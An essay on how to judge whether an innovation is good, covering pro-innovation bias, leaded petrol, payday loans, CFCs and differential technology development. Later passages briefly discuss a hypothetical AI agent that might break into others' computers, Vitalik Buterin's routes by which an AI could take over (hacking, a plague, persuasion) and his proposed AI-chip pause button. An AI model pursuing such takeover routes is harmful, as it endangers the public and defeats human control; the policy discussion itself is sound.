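In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), Everett Rogers criticises his own field, the study of how new ideas and products spread, for *pro-innovation bias*. By this he means the implication that everyone in a society should adopt an innovation, and quickly, and that nobody should alter or reject it. Researchers seldom said this openly, which made the bias harder to notice.

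Rogers thinks the bias is partly an accident of history. An influential early study looked at hybrid maize, which was profitable for all the Iowa farmers studied. Later, agencies that promoted innovations paid for much of the research. Rejected products are also harder to study, because they leave few traces and few users to interview. Researchers therefore learned much more about why people adopt innovations than about why they reject them.

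One of his examples of a harmful innovation is bottle feeding in poor countries. Companies advertised infant formula to mothers in Africa, Asia and Latin America as modern and healthy. Many families had no clean water to mix it with, and some diluted it to make it last, so babies fell ill or went hungry. Formula is reasonably safe in a house with clean tap water. A mother without clean water who ignored the advertisements made the right decision, but a study with a pro-innovation bias might have classed her as slow to adopt.

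The bias is assuming that an innovation is good without checking. Rogers still believed that most programmes to spread innovations benefit most of the people who take part. Some refusals are plainly mistakes, such as refusing to wear seat belts, which only 20–25% of Americans wore when he wrote.

### Leaded petrol and payday loans

Leaded petrol is a clear counterexample to the claim that all innovation is desirable. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The fuel gave drivers more powerful engines and was a huge commercial success. In October 1924, a year and a half after it went on sale, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The sellers suspended sales in 1925, but a committee of experts appointed by the Surgeon General found no good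 grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, and sales resumed. The evidence of harm to the general public was inconclusive, and the burden of proof was on those who wanted to stop the product.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead exposure, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. They calculated this from blood tests and past petrol sales, so the total depends on other studies' estimates of how strongly lead affects intelligence. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik found more direct evidence of harm by studying deaths. American stock-car racing was exempt from the ban on leaded fuel and used it until 2007. After it stopped, death rates among elderly people fell in the counties that held races.

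The benefits to drivers don't come close to making up for this. In 1985 the EPA estimated that removing most of the remaining lead from petrol would bring benefits worth more than ten times the extra cost of refining. Excluding the effects on adults' blood pressure, which were the most uncertain, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

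Leaded petrol is an innovation by the OECD's definition and a major one by Schumpeter's. It was never an innovation by Michels's definition. Under that definition all innovation is good, but only because the definition excludes every possible counterexample.

Stian Westlake argued in Nesta's *Wonga, Drones and Fracking* that landmines and a cure for malaria are easy to judge, but that many innovations fall in between. One of his examples was Wonga, a British company that made small, short-term and very expensive loans online. Critics said it drew poor people into debt they couldn't afford. Westlake noted that it had also found ways to approve loans at any hour and to use data to judge who would repay, and he expected banks to copy these methods.

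In October 2014, the lender Wonga agreed to write off about £220 million owed by 330,000 people, after the British financial regulator intervened over loans that customers couldn't afford. The company collapsed in 2018, and customers with valid compensation claims received about four pence for each pound they were owed. Some people whose debts were cancelled may have ended up better off, so the £220 million isn't a measure of harm.

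The evidence on payday loans in general is better. John Gathergood, Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt compared British applicants whose credit scores were just high enough to get a loan with applicants whose scores were just too low. The borrowers had more money for a short while, but later defaulted more often and were more likely to exceed their overdraft limits. But Adair Morse found that after natural disasters in California, fewer people lost their homes in places with payday lenders nearby.

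Payday lending therefore seems to have hurt many ordinary borrowers and helped some people in emergencies. Westlake was right that such a product is a mixture, but a government can treat its parts differently. Since January 2015 Britain has capped interest and fees at 0.8% of the loan per day, and the total cost at the amount borrowed, while still allowing lenders to use their software.

### The case for a presumption in favour

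Although no definition can show that innovation is usually good, evidence might. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate how much society gains on average from a dollar of research. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but from then on it reaches every level of prosperity a year late. If research normally raises income by *g* a year, the country is poorer by *g* in every later year. With a discount rate *r*, which converts future income into today's money, that loss is worth *g*/*r* of a year's income. Dividing it by the share of income spent on research, *s*, gives the return per dollar:

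(*g*/*r*)/*s* = (0.018/0.05)/0.027 ≈ 13.3.

These are American figures: income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research takes about 2.7% of national income. The total includes failed projects as well as successful ones, which is an advantage over older studies that looked only at famous inventions. But the calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, and it assumes that the gains arrive immediately. Jones and Summers try relaxing these assumptions one at a time:

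| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Gains arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Gains arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Companies' net investment in equipment and buildings also counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker also counts as a cost | $4.00 |

Even $4 would be a very high return, and other corrections would raise the estimate. Price statistics miss some improvements in quality, national income barely reflects longer lives, and people in other countries benefit too.

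Hardly any of this gain goes to the innovators. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, examined how much of the benefit of new technology American companies kept as profit. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate as about 2.2% for the period since the Second World War. The rest goes to other people, mostly customers. Innovators capture about 7% at first, and their share shrinks over time.

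Together these findings make a good case for a presumption in favour of innovation. A regulator who knows only that a product came out of research should expect it to do more good than harm. If the regulator refuses a product, the company's complaints may also understate the public's loss, because the company would have kept so little of the gain. These findings support Thierer's default of "innovation allowed" better than the meaning of the word "innovation" does.

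However, innovators also often avoid paying for the harm their products cause. The companies behind leaded petrol, for example, paid almost nothing for the damage it did to children's brains.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose 1,000 research projects cost $1 million each. Of these, 999 bring benefits of $13.3 million, and the last does $10 billion of damage. In millions of dollars, the total is

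999 × 13.3 − 10,000 ≈ 3,287,

or about $3.29 for every dollar spent. A government that had to fund all the projects or none should fund them all. But if a regulator could identify the last project and stop it, the return would be about four times as high. The average is a good guide to whether a country should spend money on research, but a regulator has to decide about one product at a time and usually knows something about it. A new payroll program belongs to a class of products that rarely hurt anybody. A model that can break into other companies' computers doesn't, and its developers can't borrow the payroll program's record.

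National income also leaves out much of the harm. Jones and Summers point out that it doesn't properly count the lives that innovation saves, and the same problem applies to the deaths that innovation causes. A narrowly avoided disaster may not show up at all. The American economy grew by about 6% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. If the crisis had ended in nuclear war, the average return to twentieth-century research would look very different. Two centuries of growth are therefore weak evidence that a new kind of technology won't cause a catastrophe.

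Scholars of innovation have only recently begun to study its harms systematically. In 2021 Gianluca Biggi and Elisa Giuliani reviewed research on the "noxious consequences" of innovation. They found several fairly separate bodies of work, on subjects such as the strain new technology puts on employees and the risks of emerging technologies. The same year, Alex Coad, Paul Nightingale, Jack Stilgoe and Antonio Vezzani introduced a collection of papers on the "dark side of innovation" and argued that their field had concentrated too much on the benefits.

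Both reviews are good evidence that innovation can do many kinds of harm and that researchers have neglected these harms. But a collection of harmful cases can't show what share of all innovations are harmful, any more than a list of air crashes can show how safe it is to fly. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that share, so a regulator who wants to know whether a particular product is harmful will have to judge the product itself.

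## Tests for calling an innovation good

A regulator that has to make its own judgment of a product needs to know what would make the product good. It could add up the benefits and harms, compare who gains with who loses, check whether the product wrongs anyone, or examine how its makers developed it. A product can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Adding up benefits and harms

Under the *welfare test*, an innovation is good if its total benefit exceeds its total harm, compared with what would have happened without it. The total includes effects on *third parties*, people who neither make nor buy the product. Suppose a new pesticide earns its maker £20 million, saves farmers £30 million and does £70 million of damage to fisheries downstream. The maker and the farmers gain, but the pesticide fails the test because its total harm exceeds its total benefit by £20 million.

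The economist William Baumol (1990) explained why inventive people often make money without passing this test. In *Entrepreneurship*, he defined entrepreneurs as people who are "ingenious and creative" in adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, so discovering a legal trick that diverts other people's money can be as entrepreneurial as inventing a better engine. He thought every society has such people, and that the rewards on offer largely determine what they do.

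Baumol's evidence is mostly historical. Respectable Romans could get rich from land, lending or public office, but not from industry. The water mill, invented in the first century BC, came into general use only in the fifth and sixth centuries AD. In medieval Europe, where industry paid better, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Baumol admits that this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, and many other things also changed in a thousand years.

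*Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023) sets out William Baumol's three categories of enterprise. *Productive* enterprise adds to the economy's net output or to its capacity to produce more. *Unproductive* enterprise, such as lobbying for a subsidy, mainly moves wealth from other people to the entrepreneur. *Destructive* enterprise, such as rhino poaching by well-organised gangs, also moves wealth but leaves society worse off overall.

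Unproductive and destructive enterprise are hard to distinguish. Suppose a company wins £10 million from a blameless rival with a clever lawsuit, and each side pays its lawyers £1 million. The £10 million is only transferred, but society loses the £2 million of useful work the lawyers could have done instead. Minniti and colleagues report that one economist would merge the two categories for this reason. The welfare test doesn't need the distinction, since both kinds of enterprise fail it.

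Productive enterprise can fail it too. Leaded petrol probably raised output, but output statistics don't record a child's lost IQ points.

To apply the welfare test, a regulator has to know every important effect, how much each one matters, and what people would have done without the product. Even with perfect information, the test can give the wrong answer. A betting app might give two million people £10 of enjoyment each and ruin 100 others, who each suffer a loss worth £100,000. The app passes because the benefit is £20 million and the harm is £10 million, but it is hard to call it good when its makers have ruined 100 lives to give many people a little fun.

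### Who gains and who bears the risk

Under a strict *distribution test*, an innovation is good only if every affected group is better off, after any compensation. The betting app fails unless somebody compensates the people it ruined for their losses. A regulator needs more information for this test than for the welfare test, because it has to know each group's gains and losses, not just the total.

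Biofuels are a real example. *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (Blok and Lemmens, 2015) describes how farmers grew more crops for fuel, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. Estimates of biofuels' share of the 2007 and 2008 price rises ranged from about 3%, by the US government, to about 75%, by a World Bank economist. Even a small rise matters to a family that spends half its income on food, and that family gets none of the benefit of cleaner fuel in cars elsewhere.

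However, too many innovations fail the strict test. Electric street lighting put lamplighters out of work, and few of them received compensation, but it would be odd to call electric lighting a bad innovation.

A milder version gives extra weight to gains and losses among poor people. Suppose 1,000 people who earn £50,000 a year gain £10 each from a product, and 1,000 people who earn £5,000 lose £5 each. The unweighted total is a gain of £5,000. If a pound matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the losses count as £50,000 against gains of £10,000, and the product fails. This seems a sensible compromise, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine whether a product passes.

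### Whether it wrongs anyone

An innovation passes the *rights test* if it uses nobody merely as a means to other people's ends and endangers nobody without justification. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a risk to people who haven't agreed to it, but it is often easier to recognise when people are being used. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of a patient, Henrietta Lacks, and gave them to researchers without asking her. Scientists grew the cells and used them to test the polio vaccine, among much else, and her family didn't find out for more than twenty years.

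The doctors wronged Lacks, but few people would conclude that the polio vaccine was a bad innovation. The rights test is therefore better for judging how people develop and sell a product than for judging the product itself. Its great practical advantage is that a regulator can find out whether patients agreed to a treatment before anyone knows whether the treatment works.

A product can violate nobody's rights and still not be good. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that rolled about 200 cigarettes a minute, far more than any worker could roll by hand. If adults who know the dangers smoke alone, they arguably violate nobody's rights, and neither does the company that sells to them. But cigarettes kill up to half of the people who never quit. A defender of the rights test could reply that addiction undermines consent. That may be right, but then whether cigarettes pass the test depends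 on how free a choice must be to count as consent.

### Responsible innovation

The *process test* judges an innovation by how people develop it. It comes from *responsible innovation*, a body of work on steering research and new products towards socially desired ends. The best-known definition of responsible innovation is by René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission. Blok and Lemmens quote him as calling it a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other" as they consider whether the process and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

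In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, von Schomberg (2013) mainly criticizes governments for leaving it to the market to determine whether products benefit society. A product has to pass official checks on efficacy, quality and safety before it goes on sale, but nobody has a formal duty to check its benefit to society. He wants publicly funded research to aim at the "right impacts", which he finds in goals that the European Union's members have already agreed by treaty, such as full employment, social justice and a high level of environmental protection.

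Treaty goals have more democratic authority than one official's idea of the good life. But the treaty also lists economic growth and competitiveness, so almost any profitable product would serve at least one of the goals. Von Schomberg himself gives an example of how hard benefits are to predict. Microsoft built its Kinect sensor for computer games, and surgeons later used it in delicate operations.

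In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined responsible innovation by four demands, based partly on a British project called SPICE. In 2011 its researchers planned to send a balloon one kilometre up on a hose and spray a little water. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth.

*Anticipation* requires a team to consider what might follow from success as well as failure. For SPICE, this meant considering how full-scale spraying might affect rainfall in other countries, not just what would happen if the hose snapped. *Inclusion* requires the team to bring in outsiders, such as members of the public, early enough for their views to change the project. *Reflexivity* requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and interests. An engineer who sees the balloon as a purely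 technical test should ask whether it might make politicians less willing to cut emissions. *Responsiveness* requires the team to be able and willing to change course or stop because of what it learns.

An independent panel judged that the project had dealt with safety and the law, but wanted more work on its future uses and on public opinion. The research council that funded SPICE postponed the flight. In 2012 the team cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that had raised worries about a conflict of interest. The balloon itself posed very little risk, but people stopped the experiment because of what it might lead to.

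A regulator can apply the process test without predicting the future, because it can learn what the developers did from records and interviews. But a good process can have a bad result. Blok and Lemmens point out that many interested groups took part in the development of biofuels, and poor people still paid more for food. Very good results can also come from a process with little public involvement, as when Howard Florey's team in Oxford turned penicillin into a medicine in the early 1940s without consulting the public.

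### Obligations that used to conflict

The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven has a more hopeful test, in which a good innovation lets people meet obligations that used to conflict. He starts from the idea of *moral overload*. *What Do We Have to Lose?* (Frank, 2019) explains this as having more obligations than one has the means to fulfil, and gives the example of a man who believes he must attend a protest in another country but can't afford the flight.

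Van den Hoven reasons that someone who ought to do *A* and ought to do *B* also ought to make it possible to do both. If that requires a new invention, the person has a duty to innovate. In slides published by TU Austria (2021), he calls this the "moral axiom" of responsible innovation.

In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, van den Hoven (2017) describes two failed Dutch projects. The first was a plan to put a smart electricity meter in every home to save energy and cut emissions. The meter could take a reading every seven seconds, and with some effort a snoop could use the readings to work out which film somebody had watched. The upper house of parliament rejected the plan. It also rejected a national system of electronic patient records because of worries about privacy and security, after ten years of work and an estimated €300 million in spending. Van den Hoven thinks both projects would probably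 have succeeded if the engineers had treated privacy as a design requirement from the start, like speed or storage.

Contact-tracing apps were a success of the pandemic. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a conflict between tracing everyone with the virus and respecting their privacy. In 2020 engineers partly resolved this conflict with apps that let phones exchange random codes over short distances. People who tested positive could publish their codes, and each phone checked for matches by itself, so no authority had a list of who had met whom. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented roughly 280,000 to 590,000 infections in about three months.

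*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* points out that innovation helps when values conflict only because of the available technology, not when they conflict in principle. For example, nobody can build a messaging service that only the sender and recipient can ever read and that the police can also read with a warrant. Governments can also resolve some conflicts without innovation. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that earlier healthcare cuts made some of the pandemic's dilemmas more likely. The obvious remedy for those is to spend more on healthcare.

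Van den Hoven's test also excludes some good innovations. The saxophone gave people a great deal of pleasure but didn't help them meet conflicting obligations. The test is more useful as a guide to what to work on. If developers ought to help the sick and ought not to endanger strangers, van den Hoven's axiom implies that they ought to look for ways to make powerful AI safe, but not that they may release it before they find them.

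### Secrets, power and foresight

Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens doubt that responsible innovation is possible in a market economy, partly because participants want different things and some have more power. If a carmaker defines the problem as dirty engines, everyone will discuss better engines, but if a city defines it as too much driving, they might discuss buses. Inviting a residents' group to the meeting doesn't give it an equal say in defining the problem.

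Another reason is that companies profit from knowing things their competitors don't, so Blok and Lemmens call the demand for transparency "highly naive". They add that companies can use secrecy to make exaggerated claims about unfinished products. The American company Theranos, for instance, said its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and kept it from outside scientists as a trade secret. The machine could reliably perform very few of them, and some patients received wrong results.

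These are good objections to complete openness, but a company can show its secrets to evaluators who have a legal duty to keep them. Drug companies already give regulators trial data and manufacturing details that competitors never see. Confidential review doesn't make a company and its neighbours equal partners, as von Schomberg's definition seems to require, but it gives outsiders someone to rely on besides the company.

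Blok and Lemmens also argue that people can't take responsibility for consequences that nobody can foresee. A draft European code would have held researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, accountable for the effects of their work on future generations. Punishing them for bad luck would be unfair, but holding them accountable would mean nothing if they faced no consequences.

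A reasonable position between these is that developers can be responsible for failing to look for dangers, or for carrying on after they find one. A court similarly blames a driver who never looked, but not one whose collision no careful driver could have avoided. In *Why Responsible Innovation?*, von Schomberg (2019) continued to defend responsible innovation as an answer to six deficits in the world's research and innovation system that keep it from serving socially desirable ends.

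### Too early to know, too late to change

A more general problem with foresight is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book on the control of technology. Early in a technology's life, people don't know what it will do, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time they know, the economy depends on the technology and changes are slow and expensive.

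The dilemma is real, but it doesn't excuse every mistake. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when General Motors put it in petrol, so the sellers had been warned. It also isn't always too late to change a design. After the Dutch parliament rejected compulsory smart meters, the government proposed a version that households could refuse and that limited routine readings to about one every two months. Parliament accepted it before most homes had a meter.

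Collingridge's own answer was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, and to introduce them in ways that reveal mistakes early and cheaply. A city that isn't sure about electric buses can buy ten and see how they do, but if it digs tunnels for a new kind of train, it has to live with them for a century.

A technology's value can stay unclear even after people adopt it, as two more of Stian Westlake's examples for Nesta show. Fracking, which extracts gas by breaking up rock, provides cheap energy that is cleaner than coal, but cheap gas may also discourage investment in renewable power. Military drones kill civilians, though many objections to them are really objections to the wars in which armies use them. Westlake considered the peaceful uses of drones at the time, such as a scheme to deliver tacos, to be minor.

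The use of drones has since supported his argument. Drones have carried blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues reported in 2022 that drone deliveries arrived at least 79 minutes sooner on average than deliveries by road, and that 67% fewer units of blood expired. But armies also use far more drones than they used to, and the blood deliveries don't make up for an attack on a hospital. As with payday lending, a government can allow some uses and restrict others without deciding whether drones were a good idea overall.

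### Responsible stagnation

Most writers on responsible innovation want better innovation and assume there should be plenty of it. Stevienna de Saille and Fabien Medvecky questioned this assumption in 2016 with a proposal they called *responsible stagnation*. They argued that an economy needn't always grow, and that the responsible choice is sometimes to slow an innovation down or do without it. They still valued some innovation, including kinds that markets neglect, such as new ways of sharing or repairing things.

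Ziegler (2020) takes a similar view in *Innovation, Ethics and Our Common Futures*. He starts from *sufficiency*, meaning enough for everyone, and wants societies to ask whether they need an innovation before asking how to produce it. He also recommends *exnovation*, which means deliberately abandoning existing products and practices, such as leaded petrol.

One argument for restraint is that improvements can defeat their own purpose. Blok and Lemmens mention the *Jevons paradox*, in which a more efficient technology increases energy use because people use the technology more. But this doesn't always happen. If a new car needs half as much fuel per mile, its owner would burn more fuel than before only by driving more than twice as far, which few drivers do.

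The proposal is a useful corrective, because a group that may discuss only how to build something can't conclude that nobody should build it. But it would have significant drawbacks as a general policy. People who already have clean water and good hospitals can more easily decide that they have enough than people who lack them, and many useful inventions came from work that no committee would have considered necessary. The case for restraint is much stronger when applied to a particular product with serious dangers than to growth in general.

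### CFCs and an AI agent

Verdicts on an innovation can change over time, as they did with CFCs. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1930 Thomas Midgley introduced a CFC to a meeting of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also let them last for decades and drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

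Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The EPA estimates that the treaty against CFCs and similar chemicals will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

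The table compares decisions to sell CFC refrigerants in 1930, to keep selling them in 1990, and to release a general-purpose AI agent in 2026. The agent can write software and do research alone for long periods, but its developer can't rule out that it will break into other people's computers.

| Test | CFCs, 1930 | CFCs, 1990 | AI agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Pass: fewer poisonings, better food storage | Fail for most uses, as substitutes arrive | Unknown: large benefits, unknown chance of disaster |
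| Distribution | Pass: buyers and neighbours both safer | Fail: rich countries use most, later generations suffer | Doubtful: non-users share the risk but may gain little |
| Rights | Pass: no known danger to others | Fail: known danger to people who never agreed | Fail unless reliably contained |
| Process | Partial: makers tested for poison and fire, public had no say | Fail for makers who ignored early warnings | Partial: tests and monitoring, but outsiders have little say |
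| Conflicting obligations | Pass: cold food without poison gas | Fail: cooling now harms the ozone layer | Mixed: may ease shortages of skilled help, but sets usefulness against control |

CFCs passed almost every test in 1930, but the people who approved of them were wrong about the consequences. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and scientists expect it to recover over Antarctica only around 2066. Weighing the benefits more carefully would not have helped, because nobody knew what the gas would do to ozone. In 1930 Sydney Chapman had only just published the first good theory of how ozone forms. A product that broke down within a week of escaping would have been less risky than one that lasts for decades.

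By 1990 the tests gave largely the same results for CFCs, but those results still differed by use. Hairspray doesn't need CFCs, while many people with asthma then relied on inhalers that contained them. Governments later let companies keep making CFCs for inhalers until substitutes were ready. They also dealt with the unfair distribution by giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

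The process verdict for 1990 is worst for companies that waited for proof. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging ozone. It decided to stop in 1988. DuPont kept its promise, but it judged the evidence by its own standard and sold CFCs for another thirteen years. A developer that promises to stop when somebody proves its AI dangerous could also keep selling it for years while deciding for itself what counts as proof.

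Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs as well. The switch from CFCs still wasn't a mistake, because it replaced a larger problem with a smaller one.

The verdicts differ most for the AI agent. Someone who expects it to help cure diseases and thinks disaster very unlikely will say it passes the welfare test, and nobody has the numbers to prove them wrong. A company whose computers the agent attacks can still object that the developer exposed it to a danger it never accepted. The rights and process tests are more useful to a regulator here because they depend on facts it can check now, such as whether the developer contained the agent and whether the developer changed anything after the last break-in.

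### Whether a good innovation has to be safe

If the welfare test counts harms, safety might seem to be just one part of being good. Large enough benefits could then outweigh any danger, and a separate safety standard would be unnecessary.

An innovation can be good even if some versions of it are too unsafe to allow. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine of 1955 was one of the best innovations of the century, but in April of that year some batches from Cutter Laboratories turned out to contain live virus. They paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The American government withdrew Cutter's vaccine, tightened the tests and resumed vaccination. Officials could stop those batches without deciding that the vaccine was a bad innovation, and Cutter couldn't have defended the batches by pointing out how many children the vaccine would save.

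"Good" describes what an innovation does for people over its whole life, while "safe enough to release" describes a particular version in a particular setting, judged on the evidence available at the time. An AI agent could therefore be a good innovation that nobody should release yet, or it could be safe but worthless.

The two judgments aren't completely independent, because a rabies patient can reasonably accept more danger than somebody trying a new sweetener. But a developer who endangers strangers can't rely on that reasoning, especially when the harm could be catastrophic and permanent. For dangers of that kind, a system should have to meet a safety standard before its benefits count.

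It doesn't follow that the state should also require developers to prove their innovations are good. Under such a rule, Adolphe Sax would have had to persuade an official that a new wind instrument was needed. Governments can deal with safe but bad products in milder ways, such as taxes, honest labels and limits on particular uses, and let people decide for themselves about most others.

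## Choosing which technologies come first

A regulator that considers one product at a time can only allow it, refuse it or ask for changes. Governments also influence which technologies arrive first, through what they fund, tax and buy, and the order can matter a great deal. Nothing obvious stopped people from discovering vaccination before they began crossing oceans. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that doing so could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

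### Defences before dangers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that governments should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He calls this *differential technological development*. If a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, he argues, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban is good enough for CFCs, because a few illegal factories won't ruin the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy all life after a single breach. Governments can still change how fast each technology arrives. For biological weapons, this means funding vaccines, sensors and protective gear early.

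The history of bans partly supports him. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. File-sharing software survived years of prosecutions because it was easy to run and many people wanted it. Frontier AI falls between these cases because training requires enormous data centres, but many governments and companies want the result.

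Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea usable by research funders by sorting technologies into classes. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples from biology. Experiments that make a virus spread more easily are *risk-increasing*. A *safety technology* changes the risky thing itself, for instance by deliberately building a weak point into the laboratory virus. A *defensive technology*, such as a vaccine against the whole family of viruses, limits the harm without changing the risky thing. A *substitute* provides the same benefit with less danger. For example, a vaccine that can't spread might protect wild animals more safely than the self-spreading vaccines scientists have proposed.

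In a 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues describe their approach as one perspective among several rather than a replacement for responsible innovation. This is sensible because developing technologies in a safe order doesn't make them fair or useful. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), also drops the old name.

Safety standards can also change which technologies come first. Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that could help design a pathogen until every company selling custom DNA checked its orders for dangerous sequences. AI developers would then have a strong reason to help pay for the checks.

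### How solar power got cheap

Governments deliberately sped up the development and adoption of solar panels, which are a substitute for coal plants. In the 1950s solar cells cost hundreds of dollars per watt, and the American space programme was one of the few buyers that could justify the price. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years, which brought in many more buyers.

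Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments. After ten doublings, the price is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. Early doublings cost less because they require fewer panels. Going from 1 megawatt to 2 takes one megawatt of purchases, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand times as many panels for the same 20% cut. A government with a modest budget can therefore help a technology most while it is new. Some of the price drop came from research and cheaper materials rather than sales, so subsidies probably achieved less than this calculation implies.

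Solar power was also an easy choice, because hardly anyone doubted that electricity without smoke would be an improvement. But the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, as demand for energy kept growing. A good substitute makes it easier to limit the dangerous technology, but someone still has to impose the limit.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed his own version in 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralized", and "acc" stands for "acceleration". He favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, don't require people to hand more power to a central authority, and keep people safe even when the wrong people are in charge.

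An air filter that removes viruses meets both criteria. Making every citizen wear a camera so that computers can watch for bomb-making might protect people, but it would give the operators a dangerous amount of power. A powerful AI model that anyone can download spreads power widely but may help attackers more than defenders. The criteria conflict when protection depends on central control. For example, checks on DNA orders work best if every seller uses the same list of dangerous sequences, so somebody has to control the list. Buterin treats central control as a matter of degree, but he doesn't say how much a given amount of protection would justify.

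Buterin applies the idea to AI by asking how an AI could take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, so he wants better defences against each. These would also be useful against human criminals, so even someone who doubts that an AI would attempt any of this has good reason to want them. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, has launched a programme for startups inspired by his essay.

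The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if superintelligence is only about five years away, building good technologies faster won't be enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin accepts that this could be true. He would begin with liability, and if that proved too weak, he would build a pause button into industrial AI chips. Each chip would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured army. The button would be meant to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if needed.

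The design is clever, but every major power would have to let foreign officials switch off its data centres, and chips already in use wouldn't have the feature. Buterin proposes it as part of an alternative to central control, yet it would need much more international agreement than a national licensing law. He considers it a stopgap because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

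### Tools for workers

Some economists want to steer AI for the sake of jobs. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people at more and more tasks. They think this goal rewards developers for copying human abilities instead of extending them, and concentrates power in an engineering elite. Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has long argued that governments should encourage tools that extend what workers can do.

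Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggestions from an AI model while chatting with customers. The workers solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. A company could use similar technology to answer customers without a worker.

Acemoglu thinks companies too often choose technologies that replace workers, partly because of taxes. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at about 5%. A company can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job no better. Taxing both alike would remove this bias without requiring officials to guess which inventions are good for workers.

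Anything more ambitious is difficult, because the same tool can help workers or replace them. If 100 support workers each become 15% faster and the number of customers stays the same, 87 of them can do all the work. If the better service attracts 15% more customers, all 100 are still needed. The tool's inventor can't know which will happen. Replacement is sometimes welcome, as when a robot defuses a bomb.

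### Whether medicine needs general AI

Russell claims that people can have AI for medical diagnosis and economic development without an AGI nobody can control, which is also a claim about which technology to build. The Verge quotes him as saying that the industry must "choose a different technology path" with safety built in from the beginning. If he is right, narrow AI is a substitute for general AI, and society would lose much less from a strict standard for general AI than the standard's critics fear.

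The best example on his side is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write an email or break into a computer. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which has saved biologists an enormous amount of laboratory work, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

But AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and few fields have a collection like that. General models can read the literature, write code and combine ideas from different subjects. A general model disproved the unit distance conjecture without anyone having to build a special system for the problem. As general models do more of the work in science, refusing them delays more discoveries.

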